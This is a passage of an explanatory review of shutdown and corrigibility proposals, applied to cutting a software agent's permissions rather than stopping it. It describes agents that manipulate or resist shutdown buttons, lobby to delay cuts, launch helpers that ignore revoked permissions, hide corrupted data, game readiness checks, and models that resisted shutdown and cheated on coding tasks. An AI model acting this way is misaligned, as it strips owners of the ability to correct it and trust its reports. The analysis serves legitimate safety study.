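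Whether an algorithm passes depends on how it learns the value of an action. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep a table Q of estimated values, which they update after each step. In Q-learning, the estimate for the last action moves towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, a′ ranges over the actions available there, and γ is a discount on later rewards. The algorithm assumes that the agent will take the best available action next, whatever it really does. Sarsa moves towards r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next, including one that a person forced on it.

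In a simplified version of the warehouse that ignores discounting and the walk outside, Q-learning values a trip outside at 1, because the best action there is carrying a box. Sarsa averages the 1 from dry days with the 0 from wet days and values the trip at 0.5, so a Sarsa agent prefers sorting boxes, which is worth 0.6.

Q-learning needs no compensation. An interruption changes only the agent's behaviour, not its reward function, and Q-learning's estimates don't depend on that behaviour, so the two terms in Armstrong and O'Rourke's formula are equal. Sarsa needs a small change so that it updates its table using the action it would have chosen itself.

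An interruption in this framework can impose any substitute behaviour, so it could confine an agent to reading without stopping it. But the guarantees hold only if the agent keeps exploring, so early in training an order to interrupt must sometimes fail to take effect. No owner would accept that when the agent's authority must be reduced urgently. The result for Q-learning also assumes a finite set of situations that the agent can revisit indefinitely.

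*Utility indifference*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains AI alignment, raises the more basic objection that these algorithms are easy to interrupt because they can't represent the possibility of being interrupted. An agent that reads its owner's messages and understands what a revoked permission means for its task could represent that possibility.

### A smooth transfer and an indifferent agent

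Compensation resembles bumpless transfer, although this comparison is an extrapolation, not a result from either field. In both, the designer adds a term at the switch so that a quantity doesn't jump. The water heater's new controller received a memory of 7.5, which kept its output at 8 kW, and the migration agent receives a reward of 6, which keeps its total expected value at 10. The right term depends on conditions at the switch, so one fixed in advance will usually be wrong.

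Unlike the heater's memory, the compensating reward was designed not to affect what the controller does next. Armstrong and O'Rourke call their method a "seamless transition", which could mislead someone who wants an orderly handover. The compensation guarantees only that the agent had no reason to resist the cut. Even with perfect compensation, the agent might still restart from batch one, lose track of the 40 redirected customers, or leave the queued deletion in place.

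Conversely, an agent could have an excellent handover record and continue its audit flawlessly after spending the previous hour hiding evidence that would have led to an earlier cut in its authority. The owner needs both methods, and success with one is not evidence of success with the other.

### Using the switch to avoid bad luck

Soares and colleagues found that their own correction leaves room for manipulation. For example, an agent's normal goal might be worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches the coin, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the normal goal's expected value given no press would be 10. The correction gives the agent that same value when the button is pressed, so the agent expects 10 either way and builds the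 arm.

The migration agent could do the same by arranging to lose write access whenever a batch went badly, so that it would receive the value of a good batch every time.

A counterexample with paperclips and staples shows both the flaw and a repair. An agent that wants paperclips builds a helper and goes to sleep. The helper will receive enough material to make between 1 and 10 paperclips, with each number equally likely. The helper can also press a button that changes the sleeping agent's goal to staples, and can then make 42 staples.

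If the helper never presses the button, the agent expects 5.5 paperclips. Suppose instead that the helper presses it whenever the agent receives 5 units or fewer. In the remaining cases, the agent makes 8 paperclips on average. If the compensation is based on that average, the agent's total after a press is 42 + 8 − 42 = 8. The agent now expects 8 whether or not the helper presses the button, but only because the helper presses it in all the bad cases.

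The fix is to base the compensation on what the agent would have made in the same cases if the button had failed to change its goal. With 1 to 5 units, the agent would have made 3 paperclips on average. It then expects 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 3 = 5.5, and gains nothing from the scheme. The same fix works for the coin. Once the coin has landed tails, the normal goal is worth 0, so the agent receives nothing extra for pressing the button.

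This is another reason to calculate compensation from the actual situation at the switch. If batch six has gone badly by then, the agent should receive the value of continuing from that bad batch, not from an average one.

Even with this repair, an indifferent agent plans as if the cut will never come. Suppose another team offers help worth 0.1 if the agent guarantees it will finish tonight, and breaking the guarantee would reduce the value of the read-only mode by 5. Without a cut, the agent gets 10.1. With a cut, the read-only mode is worth −1 and the compensation rises to 11.1, so the total is still 10.1. The agent therefore accepts the offer even if a cut is almost certain, and if the cut comes, the owner is left with a broken guarantee.

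Small incentives can also upset exact indifference. In another of Holtman's simulations, the agent could press the button or disable it permanently. When neither action affected car production, pressing, disabling and ignoring the button were equally good for the agent. If an action reduced production by 1% for one step, the agent left the button alone, and if it raised production by 1%, the agent took it.

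Holtman proposes making tampering difficult. For example, an operations centre could keep sending the agent signed messages that allow it to keep using its old goal. If the messages stopped, the agent would act as if the button had been pressed, so to disable the button it would have to forge them. Owners of software agents can already apply the same principle by granting permissions that expire unless the owner renews them.

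### Neglecting the means of control

An indifferent agent won't make even a small sacrifice to keep itself controllable. Soares and colleagues imagine such an agent writing software for the heavy machinery on a construction site. It could make the machines stop safely when someone presses the agent's shutdown button, but it won't if that takes any extra effort, however much damage the machines might do.

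Suppose the migration agent could launch a helper script that ignores revoked permissions. The script would save a little time, raising the value of full authority from 10 to 10.1. But if the owner cut the agent's access, the script would wreck the routing list and make the reduced mode worth −96. The compensation would then rise from 6 to 106.1, so the agent's total would be 10.1 with or without a cut. The agent therefore launches the script, because the formula compensates it for damage that it chose to make possible.

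Holtman argues that this problem arises partly because the model puts the agent's utility function outside the world, where nothing can change it. If the function is part of the world, the agent has a reason to protect it, along with the correction it contains, because a successor with an altered function would pursue the agent's current goals less well. In simulation, the agent avoided changes to its reward function that would have altered its later behaviour. But a visitor could persuade it to delete the correction by offering six petrol cars, and it had no preference between a second assembly line that obeyed stop signals and one that didn't.

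Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn that an agent could delete the correction without gaining or losing any expected reward. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full value of the new mode. If the formula subtracts only 99% of it, the agent receives 6.04 when its access is cut to read-only, for a total of 10.04. This gives the agent a reason to keep the correction, but it also makes the agent slightly prefer being cut.

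The owner can handle much of this outside the agent, because a fenced routing list would reject the script's requests no matter why the agent launched it.

### No reason to prepare

A smooth reduction depends on work done in advance, such as writing undo actions and keeping the handover record up to date. This work takes time from the main task and is useful only if the reduction happens.

Suppose such preparation lowers the migration agent's payoff by 0.1 when there is no cut and raises the value of the read-only mode from 4 to 7. The owner benefits if cuts are at all common. But preparing also reduces the agent's compensation for a cut from 6 to 2.9, so the indifferent agent doesn't prepare, because it would get 9.9 instead of 10 whether or not a cut happens.

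Holtman's factory agent behaved this way. In one simulation, it was going to lose its ability to make electric cars at step ten, and it could have prevented this at step three by giving up a single petrol car, but it didn't. After people pressed the button, it made electric cars for a few steps and then produced nothing for the rest of the factory's life. In another simulation, it interrupted production at step six to improve its petrol line, although people were about to press the button and it would never use the improvement.

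Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at a concert and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. If it cares about both jobs from the start, it gives everybody a wristband so that it can sell more drinks. The correction stops this by cancelling any benefit in the second job from what the robot does in the first. Tidying up before a cut in authority is also an action in one mode for the sake of the next, so the correction cancels the benefit of that too. A better formula could not simply fix this, because the same cancellation stops the robot from giving everybody a wristband.

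Orseau and Armstrong recognise the problem for interruptions the agent knows about in advance, such as one at 2 am every night. They want the agent to arrange its current tasks so that the interruption does little harm, and say this may require "a completely different solution".

### Preparing without trying to influence the cut

One candidate is causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes it as choosing the plan that does best across two imagined worlds, one where the owner gives the instruction and one where the owner doesn't. The weight on each world is fixed, so the agent ignores any influence its actions have on which one comes about.

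With equal weights, the migration agent scores 10 + 4 = 14 if it doesn't prepare and 9.9 + 7 = 16.9 if it does, so it prepares. Launching the reckless script scores 10.1 − 96 = −85.9, so the agent doesn't launch it. Hiding the corrupted copies scores 9 + 4 = 13, which is worse than reporting them. The agent also gains nothing from the arm that presses the button after tails, because it evaluates each world as if the instruction had been imposed from outside, and so learns nothing about the coin from the instruction.

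Carey and Everitt confirm that such an agent avoids building helpers that can't be shut down, if it has a way to remain obedient. But it has no particular reason to keep people well informed, so they may not know when to tell it to shut down.

Fixed weights can also make the agent give up too much normal work. With equal weights, it would sacrifice almost 3 units of normal work to gain 3 units in read-only mode, even if the real chance of a cut is 1% and the gain is therefore worth only about 0.03 units. The owner could choose weights closer to the real odds, but if the weights changed whenever the agent's behaviour changed the odds, the agent would again have a stake in whether the cut happens.

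An agent that cares about its next mode may also prepare for it in ways the owner dislikes. For example, the migration agent will keep write access to its own working folder after the cut. It could copy all the customers' records there beforehand, which would help its audit but expose the customers' data.

### Paying for readiness

The owner could instead reward a clean handover. Whether this gives the agent a stake in whether the cut happens depends on when the owner gives the reward. The table uses the same figures as before, with full compensation for any cut. Each cell lists the agent's total without a cut, then with one.

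| Extra reward | Unprepared agent | Prepared agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 / 10 | 9.9 / 9.9 |
| Bonus of 2 for a clean handover after a cut | 10 / 10 | 9.9 / 11.9 |
| Penalty of 2 for a messy handover after a cut | 10 / 8 | 9.9 / 9.9 |
| Reward of 0.5 for being ready, cut or no cut | 10 / 10 | 10.4 / 10.4 |

The bonus encourages preparation if the agent thinks a cut is at least 5% likely, but it also makes a prepared agent want the cut. (If the owner includes the bonus in the value of the new mode, the compensation cancels it. It can then encourage tidy work after the cut but not preparation beforehand.)

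The penalty's apparent advantage, that a prepared agent has no stake in the reduction, holds only if the agent is sure the handover will go well. If it sees a 25% chance of a bad handover, it expects to lose 0.5 from the reduction and has a reason to delay it. That reason is strongest in the middle of a difficult operation, which may be when the owner most needs to intervene.

Rewarding readiness itself avoids both problems. The prepared agent gets 10.4 whether or not the cut comes, and the unprepared one gets 10. Holtman tested a version of this in the factory. Until someone pressed the button, the agent received a penalty of 10,000 whenever the work it could do after a press would be worth less than a set minimum. With this penalty, the agent gave up the one petrol car at step three and kept its ability to make electric cars. It also built only helpers that obeyed stop signals. The penalty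 didn't depend on when people pressed the button, so it gave the agent no new reason to lobby.

The readiness reward must count as part of the old mode's value, so that the compensation covers the future readiness rewards the agent would otherwise lose when its authority is cut. The owner also has to check readiness at times that don't depend on cuts, for example after every batch or at random. If the owner checks only when cutting authority, the reward again acts as a bonus or penalty tied to the cut.

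A simpler compromise is to undercompensate the agent slightly, so that it cares a little about how the new mode turns out. When Holtman gave the agent 90% of the correct compensation, it stopped building helpers that ignored stop signals but started lobbying for delay again. With the migration figures, 90% compensation would leave an unprepared agent 0.6 worse off after a cut, and it would prepare only if it thought a cut was more than about 32% likely. The agent would therefore have a stake in whether the cut happens, without much of the benefit of being prepared for it.

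Holtman's readiness term can be interpreted as a reward for staying inside the safe set of the reduced authority, though the paper doesn't describe it that way. As with the safe set, someone has to define what counts as ready. The agent has no reason to do more than that definition requires, and it may pass the check without being prepared, for example by writing a neat handover record that omits the awkward cases. A very large penalty for being unready also makes the agent put readiness ahead of everything else, so it might delay urgent redirects to perfect its undo actions.

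### What an owner can use today

Language-model agents have no explicit utility function, so an owner can't calculate a compensating reward or check that an agent has become indifferent. The theory is more useful as a guide for developers scoring agents in training and owners writing instructions.

If a developer scores only finished tasks, the agent learns to treat a cut in its permissions as a loss. The theory suggests scoring a run that includes a cut on how well the agent was doing when the cut came, plus how well it used its remaining permissions. The developer could also inspect the handover record and undo actions at random points in every run, including runs without a cut. No experiment described here has tested whether this would make a language model indifferent to cuts, and a model could earn high scores in training while still preferring to keep its access.

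An owner's instructions can create a stake too. If the migration agent's prompt requires it to move all 1,000 records, it can't succeed after losing write access at batch six. The agent has less reason to avoid the cut if its prompt says that a complete and accurate handover at any point counts as success. The owner should also tell it to be ready for a handover throughout the job, because if it first hears about this at 14:32, it will be too late to do most of the preparation.

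## How a reduction compares with shutdown

Utility indifference and safe interruptibility are two of several proposals for getting an agent to accept shutdown. The others rely on self-doubt, gaps in the agent's preferences, strict priorities, a changed reward, or a wish to be switched off. None of these proposals covers an agent that loses a permission and keeps working, so the conclusions below about partial cuts in authority are extrapolations. Some extend easily to such cuts, but one would give the agent a reason to resist them.

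### Deferring to an owner who may know better

In the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, a robot can act at once, do nothing, or let a person decide whether it should act. The robot wants what the person wants but isn't sure what that is. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) explains that the robot's best choice depends on how uncertain it is and how rational the person is.

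Suppose the migration agent is about to start a batch. It estimates a 60% chance that the batch will be worth 10 units to the owner and a 40% chance that it will do 10 units of damage. Going ahead is worth 2 units on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the agent asks an owner who knows which case it is, the owner will approve a good batch and stop a bad one, so asking is worth 6 units on average.

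If the owner makes the wrong decision with probability e, asking is worth 6 − 10e, which is better than going ahead only when e is below 40%. An agent that is 95% sure the batch is good expects 9 from going ahead, and will ask only if the owner is wrong less than 5% of the time. When the stakes are equal on both sides, the agent defers only to people who are wrong less often than it expects to be, so a confident agent seldom defers. Benavoli and colleagues similarly prove that an agent supervised by people of limited rationality will stay under their control only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about what they want.

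*Corrigibility Transformation* objects that the game assumes an agent that is already trying to serve the person's interests, which nobody knows how to guarantee. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, adds that people must be able to judge when to stop the AI and then do it, although they may be tempted to keep enjoying its benefits. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues in partial reply that the agent only has to care about people's values enough to treat an urgent request as evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, even if it doesn't share all of those values.

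Partial cuts make asking more valuable because the owner has more answers to choose from. If a read-only audit is still worth 4 when the batch is bad, the owner can limit the agent to the audit in that case, and asking becomes worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6.

But many reductions carry no information about the agent's work. If an approval lapses on a timer, nobody has judged the batch, so the agent still expects 2 from going ahead and 0 from holding back. Asking for a new approval is better than either if somebody is there to answer. If nobody is there, as over a holiday, the agent no longer has a reason to defer. Self-doubt is therefore a poor basis for obeying routine restrictions, which are the most common kind.

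Benavoli and colleagues show that someone who has to choose between options they can't compare may choose differently each time, and so look less rational to the agent than they are. An owner choosing among several levels of authority will face such choices more often than an owner with a single off switch. It would help to let the owner record that neither option was clearly better.

### Having no preference about when to stop

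The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved that the shutdown problem doesn't depend on the details of any one design. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes Thornley's setting, in which an agent can leave a shutdown button alone, make a press less likely, or make one more likely. Under six assumptions about how the agent forms preferences and plans, it will try to prevent a press if it prefers the outcome it expects without one, and try to cause a press if it prefers the outcome it expects with one. Thornley also argues that any agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.

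The proposed remedy is to train agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length. Such an agent prefers collecting two coins in five steps to collecting one in five steps, but it has no preference between either of those and any two-step history. Because a shutdown shortens the history, the agent has no preference between being shut down and carrying on.

An agent with no preference between two options still has none after somebody adds a small bonus to one of them. This differs from valuing the two equally, where any small bonus breaks the tie. Holtman's indifferent factory agent, for example, pressed or disabled its button for a 1% gain in production.

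Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents this way in small grid worlds, where the agents collected coins and could press a button to make the game longer. They scored the agents on two measures. Neutrality is

−Σ Pr(l) · log₂ Pr(l)

where Pr(l) is the probability that the game lasts l steps. It is highest when the agent makes every length equally likely. Usefulness is the number of coins the agent collects as a share of the most it could have collected in a game of that length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both.

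*Revisiting the shutdown problem* objects that this training makes agents less productive. In one example, a game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins. A fully neutral agent presses it only half the time, and would do the same even if the extra steps offered a thousand coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary one. Whether the lost productivity is justified depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without this training.

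The guarantee no longer applies to a partial reduction. Suppose the migration agent will run until six o'clock whether or not it loses write access. The two histories have the same length, so the agent may prefer one to the other. If full authority is worth 10, read-only access is worth 4 and avoiding the cut reduces the value by 1, the agent prefers avoiding the cut, which is worth 9, to accepting it, which is worth 4.

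A companion rule of Thornley's makes this worse. It forbids an agent from choosing an option if another does at least as well no matter when shutdown happens, and better for at least one shutdown time. The rule normally stops an agent from wasting resources on delaying shutdown. But if the agent is always more productive with full authority, avoiding a reduction may do better for every possible shutdown time, and the rule would then forbid the agent from accepting the reduction.

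A natural fix would be to train the agent to have preferences only between histories with the same sequence of permissions. It would then have no preference between keeping its write access and losing it. But permissions can change in many more ways than a shutdown can occur. A shutdown could come before any of the migration's ten batches or not at all, which gives 11 possibilities. If the owner can withdraw three permissions separately, each before any batch or never, there are 11³ = 1,331 possibilities, not counting those in which the owner restores a permission. The agent would also have no reason to ask for an approval it legitimately needed, since it wouldn't prefer having the approval to not having it.

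### Ranking obedience above the task

Another approach is to put obedience first, so that no amount of success at the task can make up for disobeying. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an agent five separate goals in order of priority:

1. Wait for a person's decision before acting.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Say only true things.
4. Avoid closing off future options.
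5. Do the task well.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of the five scores, with weights far enough apart that a lower goal can't outweigh a higher one. If α₁ to α₅ are the weights and B is the most the task can be worth, one of the conditions is

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

If B is 10, weights of 100, 60, 50, 45 and 1 satisfy this, because 100 is more than 50 + 22.5 + 10. Nayebi proves that an agent with suitable weights will always wait for the person in a one-step version of the off-switch game, even if each knows things the other doesn't and the person makes mistakes. A second theorem covers longer tasks and agents that create other agents. If the agent has learned each goal with only a small error, its chance of breaking a safety rule stays below a known limit.

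When values are ordinary numbers, a valuable enough task can outweigh any finite penalty for ignoring a shutdown instruction. Nayebi avoids this by capping the value of the task. Benavoli and colleagues go further and give obedience infinitely more weight than the task. They use lexicographic preferences, which compare options on the task only if they are equally good on obedience. They also show that the value of shutting down must depend on what the person has said. If shutting down always earned the same bonus, a large bonus would make the agent shut down when told to stay on, and a small one would let it carry on when told to stop.

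The usual objection to strict priorities is that they magnify tiny risks. In Nayebi's scheme, waiting scores 1 and acting alone scores −1, so with the weights above the difference is worth 200 units of task value. The agent would give up 1 unit to make disobedience half a percentage point less likely. If the gap were infinite, it would give up the whole task for any reduction in that chance, however small. An agent that can never be sure its list of permissions is up to date might then spend all its time rechecking it. Finite weights limit such behaviour, which favours Nayebi's version for an owner who wants the work done.

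Of these proposals, strict priorities extend most naturally to partial cuts. Nayebi's first goal already applies to individual actions, and an agent that switches itself off fails to wait under this goal, which discourages it from giving up early. An owner could define the goal as acting only within current permissions. In the migration, the agent would then put this rule above finishing batch six, so it wouldn't redirect record 541 after losing write access.

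Each of the other goals has a flaw that makes it less suitable. Nayebi's truthfulness score penalises false statements but not silence, so an agent that says nothing about the split batch gets full marks. The off-switch score falls whenever the chance that the switch works changes, even if it rises, so the agent has no reason to repair a broken switch. An agent that ranks keeping options open above its task may refuse to delete the 500 originals in batches one to five, even though the owner asked it to.

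A strictly obedient agent also carries out a badly timed order exactly. If the owner withdraws write access after the fortieth redirect, the agent stops there. An owner who wants it to finish the batch first has to say so in the order.

The order must also come from the right person. Perez recounts a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had taken the owner's display name. Checking who gave the order matters more when an agent gives obedience a higher priority.

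### When obeying is not enough

Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit to the person do not guarantee each other. A perfectly obedient agent may still leave its owner worse off on average, and an agent that benefits its owner may ignore its off switch.

Carey and Everitt (2023) set out three conditions that together ensure people don't lose out on average. As Nayebi restates them, obedience means the agent shuts down when told to. Vigilance means the person orders a shutdown whenever, given what they know, that is better than letting the agent act. Caution means shutting down immediately does no harm on average.

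Each condition is harder to meet when the owner wants the agent to keep working. Obedience requires the agent to respect the new limits for as long as they last. Vigilance requires the owner to choose the best of several levels of authority, and the value of each level depends on how well the agent would use it. To compare a full stop with read-only access, for example, the owner has to know whether the agent would carry out a sound audit or keep retrying refused writes.

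The caution condition changes the most between shutdown and a reduction in authority. In Nayebi's one-step game, it only has to hold at the start. The migration easily meets it then, because stopping before the first batch harms nobody, but no longer meets it after the fortieth redirect. If the owner may cut the agent's authority at any time, the condition has to hold at every such time and for every level of authority the agent might be left with. In control theory terms, the agent has to stay inside the safe set of each reduced mode.

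*Corrigibility Transformation* suggests leaving vigilance and caution to the agent's original goal. That works if the goal already covers the harm that stopping could cause. A goal of moving 1,000 records doesn't cover that harm, because it gives the agent no reason to care what state the records are left in if someone interrupts the move.

### Rewarding the agent as if it could refuse

*Corrigibility Transformation* changes how an agent's goal scores its actions. With each action, the agent also chooses whether to accept or refuse any correction that arrives. Whichever it chooses, the action's base score is its expected value under the original goal, assuming the agent refuses corrections. A small bonus for accepting then makes that choice score slightly higher than refusing.

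In the case of the corrupted copies, reporting them is worth 10 if the agent can refuse the cut that follows, and hiding them is worth 9 because of the extra effort. With a bonus of 0.1, the scores are:

| Action | Refuse the cut | Accept the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Report the corruption | 10 | 10.1 |
| Hide the corruption | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent reports the corruption and accepts the cut. It gains nothing by hiding the problem, because its score is already calculated as if it were safe from correction. The method also makes the agent consider only the score for its next action, so it has no motive to protect its goal for the sake of later rewards.

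The paper proves that this does not reduce performance as long as nobody requests a correction, and that no other goal that makes the agent accept corrections does better by the original standard. The agent also accepts an order that interrupts an action partway through. Another version penalises the agent for creating helpers that refuse correction, but somebody has to specify which actions count as creating such helpers.

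One of the paper's experiments is the closest in this literature to a partial reduction. An agent in a grid world earns rewards for picking both ripe and unripe fruit. If it picks unripe fruit under supervision, it is corrected and from then on picks only ripe fruit, so it keeps working but does less. With the transformed goal, the agent behaved most like one that ignored the possibility of correction, as intended. Large rewards for accepting corrections worked almost as well overall, but they led the agent to pass over ripe fruit beside it and seek out supervised fruit to be corrected.

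In a test with three language models, stating the transformed goal in the prompt cut how often they tried to avoid shutdown from 73% to 1%, but they still cheated on their coding tasks about 90% of the time.

The formal results concern changes to an agent's goal, so they don't directly cover withdrawing write access, which changes only what the agent can do. An owner could extend the method by scoring each action as if the agent could also refuse to lose a permission. The agent would then have no motive to avoid losing the permission but, like an indifferent agent, it would have no reason to prepare a handover either.

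In practice, the agent also can't learn what refusing would be worth without some experience of refusing. The paper suggests that during training, a choice to accept should take effect only with a probability that decreases as training goes on. As with safe interruptibility, an owner could allow this only on test data.

### An agent that wants to be switched off

Conitzer makes shutdown the agent's main goal and useful work its second choice. The developers put an off switch behind a barrier that only a dangerously capable agent could get past. A weaker agent can't reach the switch, so it gets on with the work, but an agent that gets past the barrier switches itself off.

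Conitzer lists the assumptions a proof of safety would need. Every dangerous ability must be preceded by a lesser one that is enough to reach the switch. Developers must build and test a system that can reach the switch but is not yet dangerous before they build anything stronger. That system must use the switch at once, and the developers must then stop building more powerful ones. Conitzer calls these assumptions strong and especially doubts the last, because developers could make the switch harder to reach and continue.

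The agent also has to stop quickly and gracefully, without first rearranging the world to guarantee its shutdown. Another risk is that people could rely on such an agent for years, then suddenly lose it when it finds a way to reach the switch. Conitzer proposes barriers that an agent either gets past immediately or never does, which makes a late shutdown unlikely.

A valve that only reduced the agent's authority would lose most of the benefit of one that shut it down. Shutdown is safe because a dangerous agent does nothing afterwards. An agent that drops to read-only access keeps all its abilities and keeps working, and if it wanted less authority, it would have a reason to provoke further cuts. For example, it might corrupt a few copies to make the owner remove its remaining permissions.

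Another of Conitzer's variants is more promising for an orderly ending. The developers give the agent only the goal of being shut down, and agree to shut it down once it has done a reasonable job. An owner could similarly agree to shut the agent down after a clean handover, which would give it a reason to reach a good stopping point. It would also have a reason to get there quickly, so something other than the agent would have to check the work.

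### Tying obedience to circumstances

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* questions whether agents need to accept every shutdown. It argues that the requirement should specify when it applies, and focuses on cases where continuing would lead to catastrophe. It compares the agent to a dog that would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. The dog's preference depends on the request, and Thornley's theorem doesn't rule out such preferences once the agent has received a request and cares about what people want.

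In experiments, how models respond to a shutdown request depends heavily on how people phrase it. Some leading models have resisted shutdown, but clearer instructions eliminated the behaviour in three of them. The handover record should therefore name the person who withdrew each permission and, where possible, give the reason.

The argument transfers only partly to reductions. Almost any agent has a reason to stop if continuing would cause a catastrophe, because a catastrophe would harm almost any goal, but a split batch of customer records gives it no such reason, so it has to respect the cut for some other reason. An owner also shouldn't leave the agent to decide whether the circumstances apply, because an agent with faulty judgement may conclude that they don't, and its faulty judgement may be why its authority was cut. It is safer to write the circumstances into the permission system,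 for instance by accepting reductions only from named administrators, and to expect the agent to respect any cut the system confirms.

### What each method secures

The table compares the main methods on the four tests of coherent behaviour. Continuity means changing behaviour no more than the new permissions require, and steering means acting to cause or prevent the switch. The table shows how control methods would perform if adapted to a software agent, as with the handover record, and how shutdown proposals would perform if applied to a partial cut in authority.

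| Method | Continuity | Work ends in an acceptable state | Actions fit the new permissions | No steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Control methods** | | | | |
| Bumpless transfer | Yes, if the record is accurate | No | Helps, but enforces nothing | No |
| Safe sets and Simplex | No | Yes, if people know which states are safe | No | No |
| Minimum times between switches | Limits repeated disruption | Gives time to recover | No | No |
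| **Authorization methods** | | | | |
| Checks at the commit, and fences | No | No, and may split a change | Yes | No, but limits the gains |
| Narrow, temporary permissions | Leaves unrelated work alone | Yes, if they cover the clean-up | Yes, with a check at the commit | No |
| **Shutdown proposals** | | | | |
| Utility indifference | No | No | Only if the new goal includes them | Yes, in the model |
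| Off-switch game | No | Only if the owner knows the state of the work | Only if the cut is informative | Only if the agent doubts itself |
| Incomplete preferences | No | No | No | Not if the length stays the same |
| Strict priorities | No | Partly, by keeping options open | Yes, if the agent has learned them | Mostly |
| Corrigibility transformation | No | No | Accepts the cut | Yes, if extended to permissions |
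| Shutdown safety valves | No | No | No | No, the agent seeks the switch |

The shutdown proposals are the only methods that address steering, but they do little to help an agent pass the first two tests, because they were designed for an agent whose work is over. An owner who relies on them alone could have an agent that accepts every reduction in its authority but leaves its work in disarray each time.

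The authorization methods are strongest on the third test, but they check only one action at a time. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on permissions for AI agents and concluded that the main unsolved problems are enforcing permissions while the agent runs and limiting the combined effect of permitted actions. Batch six is an example of the second problem, since the owner had permitted each of the 40 redirects but together they left the batch split.

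For a trusted agent, most of the value comes from combining a safe stopping point, narrow clean-up rights, a check at the commit and a handover record. An owner can put these in place today because none of them requires changing what the agent values. A developer who can influence training should also reward the agent for being ready for a reduction at any time, since the other methods don't prevent it from preparing badly.

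### When to stop the agent completely

Shutdown is the better choice when the owner has reason to distrust the agent. Every argument for a reduction depends on the agent using its remaining permissions well. An agent under an attacker's control may use read access to copy customers' records, and may try to mislead staff in its messages.

The owner should also prefer a full stop when nobody has tested the reduced mode. A read-only setting may still let the agent start jobs that write, or the agent may behave oddly when half its tools stop working, and the owner would find out only in production. Sometimes no reduced mode is available. In June 2026, as Perez recounts, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Access returned fully on 1 July, after Anthropic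 trained a filter against the weakness that prompted the order.

Stopping an agent completely takes more than one switch. Perez lists six places where an owner, a provider or somebody else can halt an agent, including the model, its connections to tools, the servers and the power supply. Stopping the model doesn't cancel instructions it has already sent, and cutting off one tool may lead the agent's program to try another. No switch undoes messages, payments or changes to records. A shutdown therefore needs the same fences as a reduction, and somebody else has to deal with the unfinished work.

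### When to leave it working

A reduction is better than a shutdown when stopping would itself do harm. The 2013 rail disaster at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, is an extreme example. An engineer parked a train of crude oil on a slope for the night, relying partly on hand brakes and partly on air brakes that needed a running locomotive to maintain pressure. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The train was already parked and turning off the locomotive looked safe, but the air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died.

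A second reason to reduce an agent's authority instead of shutting it down is that other people depend on its work. When the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, it let aircraft already in the air complete their "soonest planned landing". An agent that routes hospital deliveries or balances a power grid may similarly need authority to finish work in progress but not to start anything new.

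Regulators already use both approaches. After one of Cruise's driverless taxis dragged a pedestrian in 2023, California suspended the company's permits. When the federal safety regulator objected to Tesla's Autosteer feature later that year, Tesla sent about two million cars a software update that added warnings and restrictions, and the cars stayed on the road. This was possible because Tesla could limit one feature remotely.

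Reasons for stopping and for continuing often apply together, and a rough calculation can then help. Suppose that stopping the migration agent would leave Priya, who works in database operations, with four hours of work to finish batch six and check the rest. A staged reduction would take half an hour of her time if the agent is sound. An unsound agent could still cause 40 hours of repairs through its narrow permission to redirect 60 named customers. If p is the chance that the agent is unsound, the reduction takes 0.5 + 40p hours of work on average, which is less than four as long as p is below about 9%. If the permission system can grant only general write access, with which an unsound agent could cause 2,000 hours of repairs, the limit falls to below 0.2%.

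The figures are invented, but the comparison applies to other cases. An owner who is mildly suspicious of an agent can keep it working if its permissions are narrow, but the same suspicion justifies stopping it completely if they are broad.

### What the law requires

Perez argues in *The Law of Stop* that stopping an AI system is a legal and institutional task as well as a technical one, because somebody has to decide who may order a stop, what evidence justifies it, and whose knowledge counts. Perez treats partial reductions in authority as stops too, distinguishing hard stops, which revoke an agent's identity and all its authority, from soft stops, which remove permissions or tools.

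Older laws show what such rules could look like. When a US court halts dangerous work at a factory, the law doesn't let the order exclude the people needed to end operations "in a safe and orderly manner". At California's oil refineries, any employee may recommend a shutdown for safety reasons, and the qualified operator in charge may order a partial or complete one. An owner could divide authority over an agent in the same way, letting anyone raise a concern but naming the person who decides how much of the agent's authority to withdraw.

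The law on AI is much less detailed. Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything. Three of these, in the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, apply to a system in operation. None of the forty specifies the order of steps in a stop. The AI Kill Switch Act, an American bill introduced in July 2026, lists four measures but doesn't set an order for them either. One of the measures, suspending a particular pattern of use, amounts to a reduction. The bill would also require developers to preserve the model and its operating data after a stop. Congress hasn't passed it.

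Perez had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of harm involving AI, and nobody had stopped the system in about 80% of them. Where a stop was possible but didn't happen, the obstacle for agents and physical systems was mostly a lack of technical means. For fraud, deepfakes and similar harms, it was mostly a lack of legal authority.

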